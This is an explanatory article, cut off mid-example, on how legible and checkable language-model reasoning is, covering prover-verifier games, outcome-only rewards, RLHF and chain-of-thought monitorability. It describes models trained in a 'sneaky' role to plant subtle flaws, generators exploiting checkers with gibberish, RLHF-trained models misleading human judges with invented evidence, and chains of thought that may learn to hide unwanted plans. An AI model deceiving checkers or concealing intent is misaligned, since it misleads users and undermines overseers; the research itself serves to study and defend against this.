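# Legibility of AI reasoning and whether one model's work can be checked by another

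## What it means for an AI's output to be legible and checkable

In AI research, the legibility of an output is how easily a reader other than its author can follow it and spot any errors. The output may be a mathematical proof, a program or the worked solution to a school exercise. Its author is usually a large language model, a system that learns to write from large amounts of text. Checkability is the formal counterpart of legibility. It requires that a particular judge accept correct solutions and that nobody can get that judge to accept wrong ones.

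The generator produces a solution, proof or program, and the checker judges it; many papers call them the prover and the verifier. The checker can be a person, an ordinary program or a model. It can even be the generator itself, as when a user asks a model for a proof and then asks the same model whether the proof holds. Researchers disagree about whether this is wise. A model that can write a difficult solution can probably also follow it, while many other readers can't. But if the model is the only reader, nothing encourages it to write solutions that weaker readers can follow, and the misunderstanding that caused an error may also keep the model from noticing the error during the check.

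A model's answers need checking even if it has a good track record. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a student who asks a model an algebra question and gets the answer 42. The model scores 90% on algebra tests, but that score is an average over many questions and doesn't guarantee that this answer is correct.

### One problem, four solutions

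OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) includes this problem: Aliya is 3 years old, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. How old is the father? The paper also gives several model-written solutions, some deliberately wrong. The table shows shortened versions of three of these solutions and an invented fourth, the line with the squares. The last column gives the verdict of a very simple checker, a program that only recomputes the calculations in the text.

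| Solution | Correct? | Easy to follow? | Verdict of the recomputing program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 = 9, and 5 × 9 = 45 | yes | yes | accepts |
| 7² − 2² = 45 | yes | no | accepts |
| 3 × 3 = 9, and 5 × 9 = 36 | no | yes | rejects |
| 3 × 5 = 15, and 5 × 15 = 75 | no | yes | accepts |

Correctness and legibility do not always go together. The solutions that end in 36 and 75 are easy to read but wrong. The line with the squares is right because 7² − 2² equals (7 + 2) × (7 − 2), which is 9 × 5, Shawna's age times five. Few readers would see this unaided, and the rest could not tell whether the line was right only by coincidence.

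In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues compare a legible solution to a court's written opinion, which sets out the reasoning so that others can find fault with it. They measure legibility by how accurately people under time pressure judge whether a solution is correct, and acknowledge that this is only one of many possible measures.

Whether an output can be checked depends on who checks it. The recomputing program catches 5 × 9 = 36 but accepts the solution that ends in 75, because both multiplications in that solution are correct. The mistake came earlier, when the generator turned the words into numbers and multiplied Aliya's age by five instead of three. A checker that also reads the problem can catch this. A checker that has the answer key would reject both wrong solutions without reading their steps, but somebody must already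 have solved the problem to write the key.

Faithfulness is a separate property. A text is faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. Suppose the generator had met this problem in training, recalled the number 45, and then wrote out the two multiplications because solutions normally look like that. The text would be correct, legible, checkable and unfaithful. If the model's internal computation instead yielded 36 for 5 × 9, the text with that error would be faithful but wrong. Kirchner and colleagues draw a similar line between legibility and explainability, their term for an account of the model's reasoning, whether or not that reasoning is right. They hold that a model can have either without the other and that correctness matters more when the stakes are high, which seems right for someone who only needs the father's age.

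For someone who wants to know what a model is doing, monitorability seems the more relevant measure. Monitorability is how well an observer can predict or detect a model's behaviour from its chain of thought, the intermediate text that it writes before its answer. Suppose a teacher left the answer key in the prompt and the model copied its answer, 45, from the key. An observer can detect the copying if the chain of thought mentions the key, even if the rest of the text is muddled, but not if it contains only two correct multiplications. Faithfulness alone does not guarantee monitorability either, because a faithful chain of thought may use a notation that the observer cannot read.

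### Rewards for final answers alone

One reason a model might write something like the line with the squares is a common training method called reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. In its outcome-only form, the reward depends only on the final answer. The developer collects problems with known answers, and the model writes a batch of solutions to each. A grading program compares each solution's final answer with the known one and gives one point for a match and zero otherwise. The training algorithm then adjusts the model to make texts like those that earned a point more probable, and the cycle repeats, often thousands of times.

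For a problem x with the known answer y and a solution text z, the rule is:

R(x, z) = 1 if the final answer in z equals y, and 0 otherwise.

The score depends only on the final answer in z. The two plain multiplications earn one point, and so do 7² − 2² = 45 and a text in which two mistakes cancel out to give the right answer.

Training still changes the chain of thought indirectly, because some texts make a correct final answer more likely than others do. If using private shorthand or solving the problem three times raises the odds of a correct answer, training makes these habits more common. The reward does nothing to preserve a sentence that helps only a human reader. Developers often add a small penalty for straying from the starting model, whose text resembles human writing, and this pulls the chain of thought back towards ordinary prose. How strong that pull needs to be is an empirical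 question. Kirchner and colleagues gave such a penalty a small weight, and their generator still drifted into text that people struggled to follow.

Amit and colleagues list medical reasoning, computer vision and robotics among the fields that have adopted this method, under the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. They regard it as an implementation of a scheme from their own paper.

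### When checking is easier than producing

Most proposals for supervising capable models assume that recognising a good solution is easier than producing one. Sudoku is the standard example. Solving a hard grid involves trying candidates and backing up when they lead to contradictions, whereas a completed grid can be checked by confirming that each of the nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes contains every digit once and that the printed clues are still in place. Larger grids take modestly more work to check, but no known method solves every large grid in reasonable time. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, puts crosswords in the same class and connects the asymmetry to the recent success of reinforcement learning, which needs attempts to be easy to grade.

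*Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measures how much filtering by a checker improves the accuracy of a generator's answers. The generator answers a question many times, the checker scores the answers, and those with low scores are discarded. The generation-verification gap is the accuracy of the remaining answers minus the accuracy of the whole batch. If 40% of the answers were right at first and 70% are right after filtering, the gap is 30 percentage points. If the checker's scores are unrelated to correctness, the gap is zero, however confident the scores look. The generator and the checker can be two models or one.

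Factual recall is the usual counterexample to the idea that checking an answer is easier than producing it. A model that hasn't learned the year of a treaty cannot work it out by reasoning longer, and it has no other fact to check its guess against. Song and colleagues argued that producing and checking such an answer both depend on whether the fact appeared in the model's training data. They found practically no gap between the two on a set of trivia questions.

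In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught models invented facts, such as the cure for a fictitious disease. The models could confirm a half-learned fact before they could supply it, much as people can recognise a name they could not recall, but the gap usually closed with enough exposure. This suggests that trivia is better described as having a narrow gap between recognition and recall, which tends to vanish, than as having no gap.

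A task that is easy to check in principle, such as Sudoku, can still be hard for a particular model to check. Song and colleagues found that only the largest models they tested gained anything from checking their own Sudoku answers, while most gained nothing, even on four-by-four grids. They suspect that the smaller models lacked the reasoning skill for even this simple check.

Sudoku and the Shawna problem also differ in whether the answer can be checked by itself. A completed grid can be, but checking the bare number 45 without the steps means solving the problem again. That hardly matters for ten seconds of arithmetic, but it matters a great deal for a long proof, where only the text around the answer makes checking it easier than producing it.

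### Interactive proofs

Theoretical computer science has a precise account of how a weak party can check a strong one. Amit and colleagues trace it to a 1985 paper by Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff on interactive proofs. In an interactive proof, a powerful but untrusted generator exchanges messages with a checker that has limited computing power, and the checker then accepts or rejects the generator's claim.

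In a classroom illustration of this, a colour-blind checker holds two balls that look identical to him, and the generator claims that one is red and the other green. The checker puts both behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks whether he swapped. A generator with normal sight is right every time if the colours differ, but can only guess if they are the same. The chance of guessing right twenty times in a row is below one in a million, so after twenty correct answers the checker is justifiably convinced that the colours differ, even though he cannot see the difference himself.

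Two properties define a good protocol. Completeness means that some honest generator can always convince the checker of a correct answer. Soundness means that no generator can convince the checker of a wrong answer, except with a small probability called the soundness error. Soundness is a much stronger requirement because it must hold against every possible generator, including one with unlimited computing power and full knowledge of the checker's procedure, while completeness requires only that one cooperative generator exist.

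Amit and colleagues add that the checker must need less computation than the honest generator, because otherwise it could do the work itself and the definition would be trivial. So in the classical theory, the checker always has less computing power than the generator. This requirement concerns only computation, not whether two neural networks might share a blind spot. That question doesn't arise in the classical setting, because a human has proved the checker's procedure sound in advance.

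In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) proposed training two neural networks, a generator and a checker. The checker is rewarded for answering a yes-or-no question correctly, while the generator is rewarded for getting the checker to answer "yes", whether or not that is correct. The two networks therefore benefit from cooperating when "yes" is the correct answer and are opponents otherwise.

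In one example, an image may or may not contain a blue plus sign. The generator sees the image and sends a pair of coordinates, and the checker inspects that spot. If there is a plus, the coordinates show the checker where it is. If there is none, the generator's best strategy is to send the coordinates of the patch that looks most like a plus, and a well-trained checker rejects it. Nobody programs the networks to use coordinates. The hope is that they learn to do so because the checker can verify that kind of message for itself.

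Whether the generator and checker arrive at a complete and sound protocol depends on the order of play, and Anil and colleagues analysed eight versions of the game. If the checker chooses its strategy after seeing the problem, it can settle on the right answer in advance and ignore the generator, so neither network learns anything about proof. If the generator has to commit first, its safest strategy is to send messages that carry no information, since the checker would use any information against it. In the version that works best, the checker commits to a rule before the problem is revealed, and the generator then responds to that rule. The stable outcomes of this version are exactly the complete and sound protocols.

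These definitions are too strict for language models, so Kirchner and colleagues loosen them. They require soundness only against generators from the same model family as the one being examined, reasoning that those are the models whose answers people will use. They also accept a generator that is usually right and a checker that is hard, but not impossible, to fool.

In *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2025) study a checker that reads a solution step by step and answers yes or no to each step, so that the first "no" marks the first error. They point out that a low average error rate is a weak guarantee once the generator can respond to the verdicts. If a checker accepts one wrong solution in a hundred and its mistakes are independent, a generator that submits a hundred different wrong solutions has about a 63% chance of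 having at least one accepted. The real chance may be higher, because the revised solutions may look unlike anything in the checker's training data. Balcan and colleagues therefore also define a stricter goal, a checker that accepts no faulty solution on most problems.

### The same problem in code

Kirchner and colleagues warn that a very capable but poorly aligned model, one whose aims differ from those of its users, might write highly efficient code that is hard for readers to understand. Their example is a lightly adapted bitonic sorter, a sorting method that Ken Batcher published in 1968.

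The simplest way to sort a list is to find the smallest remaining item, put it next and repeat, and almost anyone can see why this works. A bitonic sorter starts from sequences that first rise and then fall. It compares each item in the first half with its counterpart in the second half and swaps the two if they are in the wrong order. After this pass, no item in one half is larger than any item in the other, and each half has a shape that lets the program repeat the process on it separately, and so on down to single items. The comparisons within a pass do not depend on one another, so a graphics processor can do them at the same time, which makes the method fast. A compact version consists of three nested loops that find each item's partner by flipping one binary digit of its position, but a reader cannot learn from those few lines alone why the result comes out sorted.

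Checking one sorted list is easy. A single pass shows whether any item is smaller than the one before it, and a count shows whether any item is missing. Checking the program that sorted it is harder, because the program has to be right for every list. Wei's examples of easy checking include a website that takes engineers years to build and a visitor moments to try out. Here too, a quick visit can show that the pages load, but it is unlikely to reveal a fault that only rare inputs trigger.

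The original bitonic sorter works only on lists whose length is a power of two. A programmer who tests it on lists of 8, 16 and 64 numbers will see it succeed every time. Somebody will discover the restriction only by understanding the loops or happening to try a list of another length, such as ten.

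## The case for a separate, weaker checker

A strong mathematician can accept the line 7² − 2² = 45 as it stands, while a weaker reader needs the steps behind it. The case for a weaker checker rests on this difference. Suppose a developer rewards a generator for solutions that a checker accepts. A checker as capable as the generator can fill in any step the generator skips, so a solution with gaps gets the same reward as a complete one. A weaker checker can't fill the gaps and gives the solution a low score, so over the course of training the generator learns to write the missing steps down.

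That is an argument rather than an experimental result, and it depends on how the weaker checker behaves. If the checker accepts anything that looks like mathematics, it only encourages the generator to write text that looks like mathematics. If it cannot recognise a valid step even when the generator writes it out in full, it gives the generator no useful feedback. A developer might also tell a strong checker to judge as a beginner would, which could create the same pressure if a strong model can reliably avoid using its extra knowledge.

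The premise about readers has some direct support. *Capable yet Parsimonious* (Luo, Ren and colleagues, 2026) found that strong models could use another model's compact reasoning with almost no loss, while weaker models got less from it and sometimes failed to give an answer that the text already stated.

### Training for the answer alone

The view comes mostly from Kirchner and colleagues, who tested it at OpenAI. They used models from the GPT-4 family and first fine-tuned them lightly on mathematical text, including human-written proofs and derivations, so the generator started out writing much as people do. The problems were grade-school word problems like the one about Shawna. The researchers took an existing collection, GSM, and added 100,000 examples they had generated with ChatGPT. They gave half of the training problems to the generator and the other half to the checker.

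The baseline generator, trained with the outcome-only rule, rose to about 80% accuracy, but its solutions grew longer because it began to solve each question in several ways. Later in training the text became largely unintelligible, although it still ended in the right answer. After about 8,000 steps accuracy fell sharply, because the solutions had reached the length limit.

Kirchner and colleagues then gave people 45 seconds to decide whether a solution was correct. The judges could reliably tell right from wrong in the starting generator's solutions. They were slower and less accurate on solutions from 3,000 and 7,000 steps into the baseline training. OpenAI reports nearly twice as many errors. Accuracy fell most on questions the generator could not solve reliably, which is where a user most needs a check.

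The baseline generator wrote too much, whereas the argument about skipped steps would lead one to expect too little. The result therefore supports the broader claim that rewarding answers alone does not keep text readable better than it supports the narrower claim that it leads a model to omit steps. A weak checker may well discourage both rambling and gaps, but this experiment can't separate the two effects.

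### The helpful and sneaky roles

To restore the pressure for legibility, Kirchner and colleagues adapted Anil and colleagues' game. One generator plays either a helpful or a sneaky role, depending on its prompt. It earns a reward for solutions that the checker scores highly, but they must be correct in the helpful role and wrong in the sneaky role. The sneaky prompt presents the task as a study aid and asks the generator to introduce a subtle flaw that changes the answer, without pointing it out.

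The sneaky role supplies mistakes that a checker would otherwise not see in training. A checker trained only on honest errors learns to recognize those, but a generator trained against its scores can happen to produce very different texts. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) documents a case in mathematics where a trained checker grew more vulnerable as reinforcement learning went on, and the generator began on its own to exploit it with empty symbols and gibberish. Kirchner and colleagues deliberately search for such weaknesses, label the resulting texts as wrong and train the next checker on them.

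Their checker gives every solution z to a problem x a score V(x, z), which can be any positive or negative number. It learns from pairs of solutions to the same problem, one correct (z₊) and one wrong (z₋), by minimising

loss = −log σ(V(x, z₊) − V(x, z₋)) + λV²

averaged over many examples. Here σ is the logistic function, σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ), which turns the difference between the two scores into a probability that the checker has ranked them correctly. If the correct solution scores 2 and the wrong one −1, the difference is 3, the probability is about 0.95 and the main term of the loss is only 0.05. If the checker has the two scores the wrong way round, that term is about 3.05. The term λV² is a small penalty on large scores. Without it, the checker could add any constant to all its scores for a problem and leave the loss unchanged.

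The reward for the generator, which they call signed relative convincingness, depends on how a solution compares with others from the same batch. The generator writes several solutions to a problem in one role, and the training program subtracts the batch's average score from each solution's score, which gives V′. Then:

- If V′ is zero or negative, the reward is −1.
- If V′ is positive, the reward is c × r × V′, where c is +1 for a correct solution and −1 for a wrong one, and r is +1 in the helpful role and −1 in the sneaky role.

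Suppose a checker gives the four solutions to the Shawna problem the invented scores in the table, which average 0.5. The plain correct solution scores 3, so V′ is 2.5, and its reward in the helpful role is 1 × 1 × 2.5 = 2.5. In the sneaky role, the generator would lose 2.5 points for the same text.

| Solution | Score V | V′ | Reward in the helpful role | Reward in the sneaky role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
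| 3 × 3 = 9, and 5 × 9 = 45 (correct) | 3 | 2.5 | 2.5 | −2.5 |
| 7² − 2² = 45 (correct) | −1 | −1.5 | −1 | −1 |
| 3 × 3 = 9, and 5 × 9 = 36 (wrong) | −2 | −2.5 | −1 | −1 |
| 3 × 5 = 15, and 5 × 15 = 75 (wrong) | 2 | 1.5 | −1.5 | 1.5 |

The line with the squares is correct, but in the helpful role it earns the same −1 as the solution with the botched multiplication because the checker does not accept it. The checker's limits therefore affect what the generator learns. This could also explain why the training lowers accuracy, since some correct methods may be hard for the checker to follow, and the generator loses points whenever it uses one.

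Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that put correctness first. A solution earned the checker's score if it was correct in the helpful role or incorrect in the sneaky role, and a fixed −2 otherwise. Training went worse. They suspect that the generator settled into a different style for each role, so the checker could recognise the sneaky style without finding the mistake. Tests with a very small classifier gave some support to this. It could tell helpful from sneaky solutions throughout training under the fixed −2, but under signed relative convincingness its accuracy fell from almost perfect in the first round to close to chance in the last.

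### How the rounds proceed

In each round, the checker trains first, on equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions. In the first round, all of these come from the starting generator. In later rounds, the developers replace some of them with solutions from earlier rounds' generators. Once the checker is trained, the generator trains against it until the sneaky role's wrong solutions score as high as the helpful role's correct ones. Both models return to their original weights at the start of the next round. Only the checker's training data carries over, and it now includes the solutions that fooled the previous checker.

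According to OpenAI, the sneaky generator gave the wrong answer 36 to the Shawna problem in round 1 and the wrong answer 75 in round 3. By round 3, it had stopped making multiplication errors and was misreading the problem instead. GPT-4 found the same tendency on a larger scale when it graded small portions of the sneaky solutions. The average portion became sounder over the rounds while the worst portion stayed bad, so the later solutions were mostly valid apart from one flaw.

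The checkers became harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues tested this by training additional generators only to deceive them, using three different rewards, and counting the training steps until each one succeeded. After the first round, no attack succeeded within 8,000 steps against checkers whose initial training used a hundredth as much computation as the generator's. Checkers trained with a thousandth as much remained vulnerable to two of the three attacks until round 4. The researchers say these tests are far from complete. An attacker with more steps or another method might still succeed.

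### The theorem and its limits

In an idealised version of the game, the checker commits to a scoring rule, and the generator responds in each role with whatever earns the most. Kirchner and colleagues prove that this game has a stable outcome, in which neither side gains by changing its strategy, exactly when the helpful generator solves every problem and convinces the checker (completeness) and no wrong solution scores above zero (soundness).

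The proof of soundness is by contradiction. At a stable outcome, the checker makes no errors on the solutions it receives. Suppose some other wrong solution would score above zero. The sneaky generator could submit that solution and earn more, so the outcome would not be stable. Anil and colleagues had a similar result for yes-or-no questions. The newer theorem covers problems with many possible answers and places fewer conditions on the rewards.

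The argument assumes, however, that the generator can be any function from problems to solutions, so it could always find the correct answer and any weakness in the checker. Real language models can represent only some of these functions, and they choose their words partly at random. Kirchner and colleagues concede both points and add that they have no guarantee that training will find a stable outcome. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, also object to the definition of completeness. They think it unnatural to require the generator to be right about everything, because a model can fail on some problems and still give checkable solutions to others. People don't fit the idealised picture either. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person may misjudge even a check prescribed step by step.

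The more serious limit here is that the theorem does not require a weak checker. A checker that already had every answer could satisfy both conditions by comparing final answers, and the generator could then pair the correct answer with nonsensical reasoning. The case for a weak checker therefore has to rest on the argument about skipped steps and on the experiments.

### Accuracy and the human trials

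Kim and Lee report that after several rounds of training against a checker with about a thousandth of its compute, the helpful generator solved roughly 60% of the test problems, compared with 80% for the baseline. This difference of about 20 percentage points is the legibility tax. OpenAI describes the same result as half the improvement from training for correctness alone.

In return, people could judge the solutions. For the main trial, Kirchner and colleagues recruited 75 people and collected 15,983 verdicts, again with a limit of 45 seconds per solution. The judges saw equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions, assigned at random. They could not use a calculator or scratch paper, worked for at most four hours and were not told whether their verdicts were right. The researchers excluded four people who did no better than chance. They also excluded problems on which a generator's 128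 attempts were all right or all wrong, about a third of the problems in each round. The results therefore apply only to problems that the generator sometimes solves.

Over the rounds, the judges became more accurate on the helpful generator's solutions and reached correct verdicts faster. By the end they did about as well as on solutions from the starting generator, which solved far fewer problems. The training thus kept worked solutions about as legible as they were at the outset, but no more so, while the generator's accuracy rose. The generator had trained only against a small model, with no reward for pleasing people, and the authors were surprised that the benefit carried over to human readers.

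Their claims about deliberate deception have a weaker basis. In an earlier pilot, ten people had a minute for each solution and judged sneaky solutions as well. Their accuracy on these fell from round to round, which Kirchner and colleagues take as a sign that the flaws had become subtler. But the judges saw the rounds in order over a month, so fatigue may explain part of the decline, or practice may have hidden a steeper one. The authors call the pilot potentially flawed. The main trial avoided this problem but included no sneaky solutions, so it didn't test how well people resist a generator meant to fool them.

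The size of the tax is uncertain too. Kirchner and colleagues think their estimate may be too high because the generator had to find the answer and explain it in the same text. A second model could instead rewrite finished solutions. They could also have stopped training the baseline earlier, when it was less accurate but more readable, though they know of no principled way to choose when to stop.

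### How much weaker the checker should be

Kirchner and colleagues varied the checker's size, so their study provides the most direct evidence on whether a weaker checker helps. The table shows the checker's compute as a share of the generator's.

| Checker's compute | Result |
|---|---|
| one ten-thousandth | unstable training; weak generators with poor legibility |
| one thousandth to about one sixtieth | much the same course of training throughout: the helpful role improves and the sneaky role finds it harder to deceive |
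| equal | the checker does not become more robust; strong generators with poor legibility |

With the smallest checker, the generator answered the Shawna problem with a long string of promises to define useful concepts, then concluded that somebody had paid 385 dollars. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a checker can be too limited to verify anything. Even among the checker sizes that worked, larger checkers were harder to exploit, so making the checker as weak as possible is a poor choice. The paper describes no run of this game with a checker between about a sixtieth of the generator's compute and equal compute, so the experiment doesn't show at what point a checker becomes too strong.

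The evidence for the equal-size result is thin, although the result appears to confirm the opening argument. The generators became accurate, but their solutions were hard to judge. Accuracy is easy to measure against known answers. The evidence on legibility comes from an appendix figure that shows the median accuracy of human judges over the rounds, and their verdicts were collected in the potentially flawed pilot, not in the trial with 75 people. The figure also includes a sample solution, but its caption attributes the sample to a very small checker, probably because of a copying error.

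The largest and smallest checkers may also have failed because of poor tuning. Kirchner and colleagues tuned the mixture of old and new solutions in the checker's training data for only one size, the checker with a thousandth of the generator's compute, which was among those that worked. They reused that mixture for the other sizes. They say they can't rule out poor tuning, though they suspect the failures are real.

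The researchers explain the equal-sized case differently from the argument about skipped steps. They suggest that when the two models are very similar, the sneaky generator can more easily simulate the checker's mistakes, so the checker never becomes robust. Both mechanisms could be at work. An experiment might separate them by counting the steps omitted from the helpful generator's solutions as the checker grows, and separately measuring how often each checker accepts the same fixed set of wrong solutions.

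The experiment shows only that, on these problems and with these settings, solutions became legible when the generator trained against a much smaller model but not when it trained against one of equal size. This result is also hard to treat as a direct test of self-checking. The two equal-sized models had different weights, because they trained on different problems and for different tasks, one to write solutions and the other to score them. The experiment measured what a generator learns over many rounds of training, whereas a user who asks a model to check its own proof is using a finished model. That model might catch an error that this training would never have taught it to avoid.

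### Rewarding human approval instead

A developer who wants text that people can follow might skip the small model and reward the generator directly for human approval. Developers do something close to this when they train chat models by reinforcement learning from human feedback. People can't rate every training example, so the developer first trains a reward model to predict their ratings and then trains the generator to score well on it.

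People can approve a wrong answer. In Kirchner and colleagues' game, the known answers determine whether a convincing solution earns or loses points. When approval is the only reward, a convincing wrong solution earns as much as a convincing right one. They tested this kind of reward with a model as the checker. The generator had no assigned role, and its reward was the checker's score. In each round they trained the generator until its accuracy fell below 20%, a sign that it had learned to exploit the checker. Repeated rounds generally delayed this drop in accuracy, but judges in the flawed pilot did not become significantly better at assessing the solutions.

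The best-known attempt to measure the effect on people is *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* by Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), who trained models on two tasks. One was to answer a two-choice question about a long story and argue for the answer. The other was to write a program for a competition-style problem. For the stories, they used two reward models, one specific to the task and one trained on general preferences from a public chatbot comparison site. For the programs, they rewarded any solution that passed the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had shown that people tend to check code with a few simple tests of their own.

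Human judges then assessed 250 questions per task, with three minutes for an answer about a story and ten for a program. In all three set-ups, they approved more answers after the model was trained, although its accuracy barely improved. The last two columns of the table give the false positive rate on questions that the models got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
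|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The judges spent slightly longer on the programs and wrote slightly more tests than before, so they had not become careless. But the wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow, so the judges relied on tests instead of reading the code, and some of these programs passed every test a judge wrote. With the stories, the trained model backed its wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more plausible invented evidence. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, their models misled people far less often. This suggests that the harm from an answer-only reward varies with the setting. It doesn't contradict the unreadable baseline of Kirchner and colleagues, who worked on a different task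 and measured errors on correct solutions as well as wrong ones.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later cast serious doubt on Wen and colleagues' figures in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found that the code cut the stories down to 482 tokens, the word fragments that models process, when the average story has about 5,000. They estimate that 86 to 88% of the shortened stories no longer contained enough information to answer the question, and a generator without that information can't learn to answer correctly. The reward models were never given the story at all, so they could only reward answers that sounded right.

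Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward, using full stories, a newer model and a prompt that asked for reasoning first. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. When they restored the shortened stories but kept their other changes, the model learned little, yet its accuracy did not fall as the reward rose. Part of the original effect may therefore have depended on the older model or the prompt. They did not repeat the human study or retrain the programming model. They did find that the training code for the original programming experiment had cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may itself have encouraged dense code.

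Chandna and colleagues report that Wen's team regards the limited information as part of the design, since real judges often can't read everything either, but they reply that the paper never mentions this. They accept that optimising for human approval can create an incentive to mislead, but think the reported effects are probably much too large. That seems fair. The numbers are an unreliable estimate of what ordinary training does, but they are still useful as an illustration of what can happen when a judge lacks the means to tell right answers from wrong ones. The warning applies to weak models as much as to hurried people. A small checker protects against persuasive errors only if it can detect them, and in Kirchner and colleagues' game it learns to do so from known answers.

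### Replications and newer models

Kim and Lee reproduced the game on a small scale with openly available models and a similar collection of school problems. Their generator, Llama-2-7b-chat, started at 9.6% accuracy. Training for correctness alone raised this to 57.0%, while the game raised it to only 22.3%. The game therefore produced about a quarter of the improvement that training for correctness alone did, compared with half for OpenAI's generator.

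The reproduction confirms that the tax can appear outside OpenAI, but its setup differed from the original. Kim and Lee used a different training algorithm and a different loss for the checker, and they gave the sneaky role the correct answer in advance to save time. Their checker had about a fifth as many parameters as the generator, a much smaller gap than in the original experiment. They stopped in round 4, when the sneaky generator could no longer match the helpful one's scores. They suspect that part of the tax arises because the generator has no room to reason before writing its explanation. They ran no trial with people, so the reproduction did not test the finding that legibility to a small model carries over to human readers.

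The original models are old, and newer ones write differently. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) studied about 84,000 chains of thought from twelve open models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi-K2-Thinking. They showed two much smaller models increasingly long portions of the chains that had led to correct answers, and recorded how often the smaller models could then finish the problem. The more accurate a model was, the less its text tended to help, though the correlation was modest (−0.39, or −0.37 after controlling for length).

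Roytburg and colleagues make a stronger claim in their abstract, that the highest-performing and most efficient models rank lowest, but the individual results are more mixed. The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, ranked eleventh of twelve in usefulness to weak readers, while Kimi-K2-Thinking, the third most accurate, ranked first. Evidently, a highly capable model can still write in a way that is useful to weak readers. The study shows that the problem persists in models newer than GPT-4, but it doesn't show whether the remedy still works, because no model was trained against a weak checker.

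It is also unclear whether the remedy would work on harder material. Kirchner and colleagues used a single collection of school maths problems, whose solutions are short and fairly standardised. A checker with a thousandth of the generator's compute can follow these solutions, but it may be unable to follow a research proof, however fully the generator explains the steps. The game would then resemble their failed run with the smallest checker. They also note that some judgements can't be explained at all. Most people, for example, can recognise a face but can't say how they know whose it is.

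The need for known answers is harder to avoid. Both the checker's loss and the generator's reward depend on whether each solution is correct, so the developer must have the answers to all the training problems. The finished checker can judge new solutions without an answer key, but the people who most need it will be working on problems that nobody has solved. Kirchner and colleagues hope that a generator trained to write legibly on many kinds of solved problems will also write legibly on unsolved ones. They could not test this because they trained on only one collection of problems.

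## The case for translating a solution after it is found

Kirchner and colleagues suggest that two models could split the work. A generator would solve the problem by any method, and a translator would then turn its finished working into a solution that a weaker reader can check.

There are two arguments for training only the translator, and not the generator, to write readable text. The first is that the generator uses its chain of thought to work the problem out, so rewarding it for readability may discourage reasoning that would have led to the right answer. The second is that training pressure on the chain of thought may teach a model to hide its intent. If a model loses points whenever its text reveals an unwanted plan, it may simply stop mentioning the plan. Training only the translator for readability keeps that pressure off the generator's chain of thought.

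The loss of accuracy may be avoidable without a translator. *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) describes a method in which one model writes out its reasoning, a program cuts the text off partway, and other models try to continue it to an answer. Training rewards the first model for reasoning that the others can follow. Its accuracy rose on a range of reasoning tests, as did three measures of how well the text reflected its actual reasoning. The method includes extra training on correctness to counter the usual loss of accuracy, so the result suggests only that developers can offset that loss. The method also puts pressure directly on the chain of thought, so the worry about hidden intent still applies. That worry is probably a better reason for a separate translator than the loss of accuracy.

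### The decoupled game

Kim and Lee turned the proposal into a training method, the decoupled prover-verifier game. They first train a generator, called the solver, only to produce correct answers. Then they freeze it and collect 16 of its solutions to each of 16,000 problems from GSM8K-Aug, an enlarged collection of grade-school word problems. They use half of the problems to train the translator and the other half to train the checker.

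The translator starts from the same base model as the generator and plays one of two roles, depending on its prompt:

- The faithful translator receives the problem, the generator's solution and the generator's final answer. It has to write a clear solution that ends in the same answer, whether or not that answer is right.
- The sneaky translator receives the problem, the generator's solution and the true answer. It has to argue convincingly for some other answer. Without the true answer, it would have to solve the problem just to know which answer to avoid.

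The checker reads the problem and a translation and estimates the probability that the final answer is correct. It first trains on translations that the untrained translator wrote in both roles. The translator then trains against this checker, normally until the sneaky role's average score overtakes the faithful role's on problems that the generator got right. The next checker trains on translations from all the rounds so far, with each round counting twice as much as the one before. Both models return to their original weights at the start of every round, and the game lasts eight rounds.

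This arrangement needs a different definition of completeness. The two versions are:

- Kirchner and colleagues: for every problem, the solution is correct and the checker accepts it.
- Kim and Lee: for every problem, if the solution is correct, the checker accepts it.

Suppose a generator solves 57 of 100 problems. It fails the older definition because it doesn't solve the other 43, even if its 57 correct solutions are perfectly clear. It meets the newer definition if the checker accepts all 57. Soundness still requires the checker to reject wrong solutions, and Kim and Lee extend this requirement to every possible wrong text, not only those written by models of the same family.

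The translator can therefore leave a wrong answer as it is. If it had to correct the answer, one model would again have to both solve the problem and explain it. A faithfully translated wrong answer is still useful if the checker rejects it, because the user then knows not to rely on it. However, checkability no longer implies accuracy, because a generator that is always wrong, paired with a checker that rejects everything, satisfies both conditions.

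Kim and Lee prove that the stable outcomes of their game are exactly those in which the translator is faithful and the completeness and soundness conditions hold. Like the earlier theorem, this one assumes that the translator can produce any text.

### A wrong answer under the reward

In one sample problem, a library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the task is to find the total. The answer is 168, but before its training the generator answered 126 because it left out yesterday's books. Suppose the frozen generator made the same mistake.

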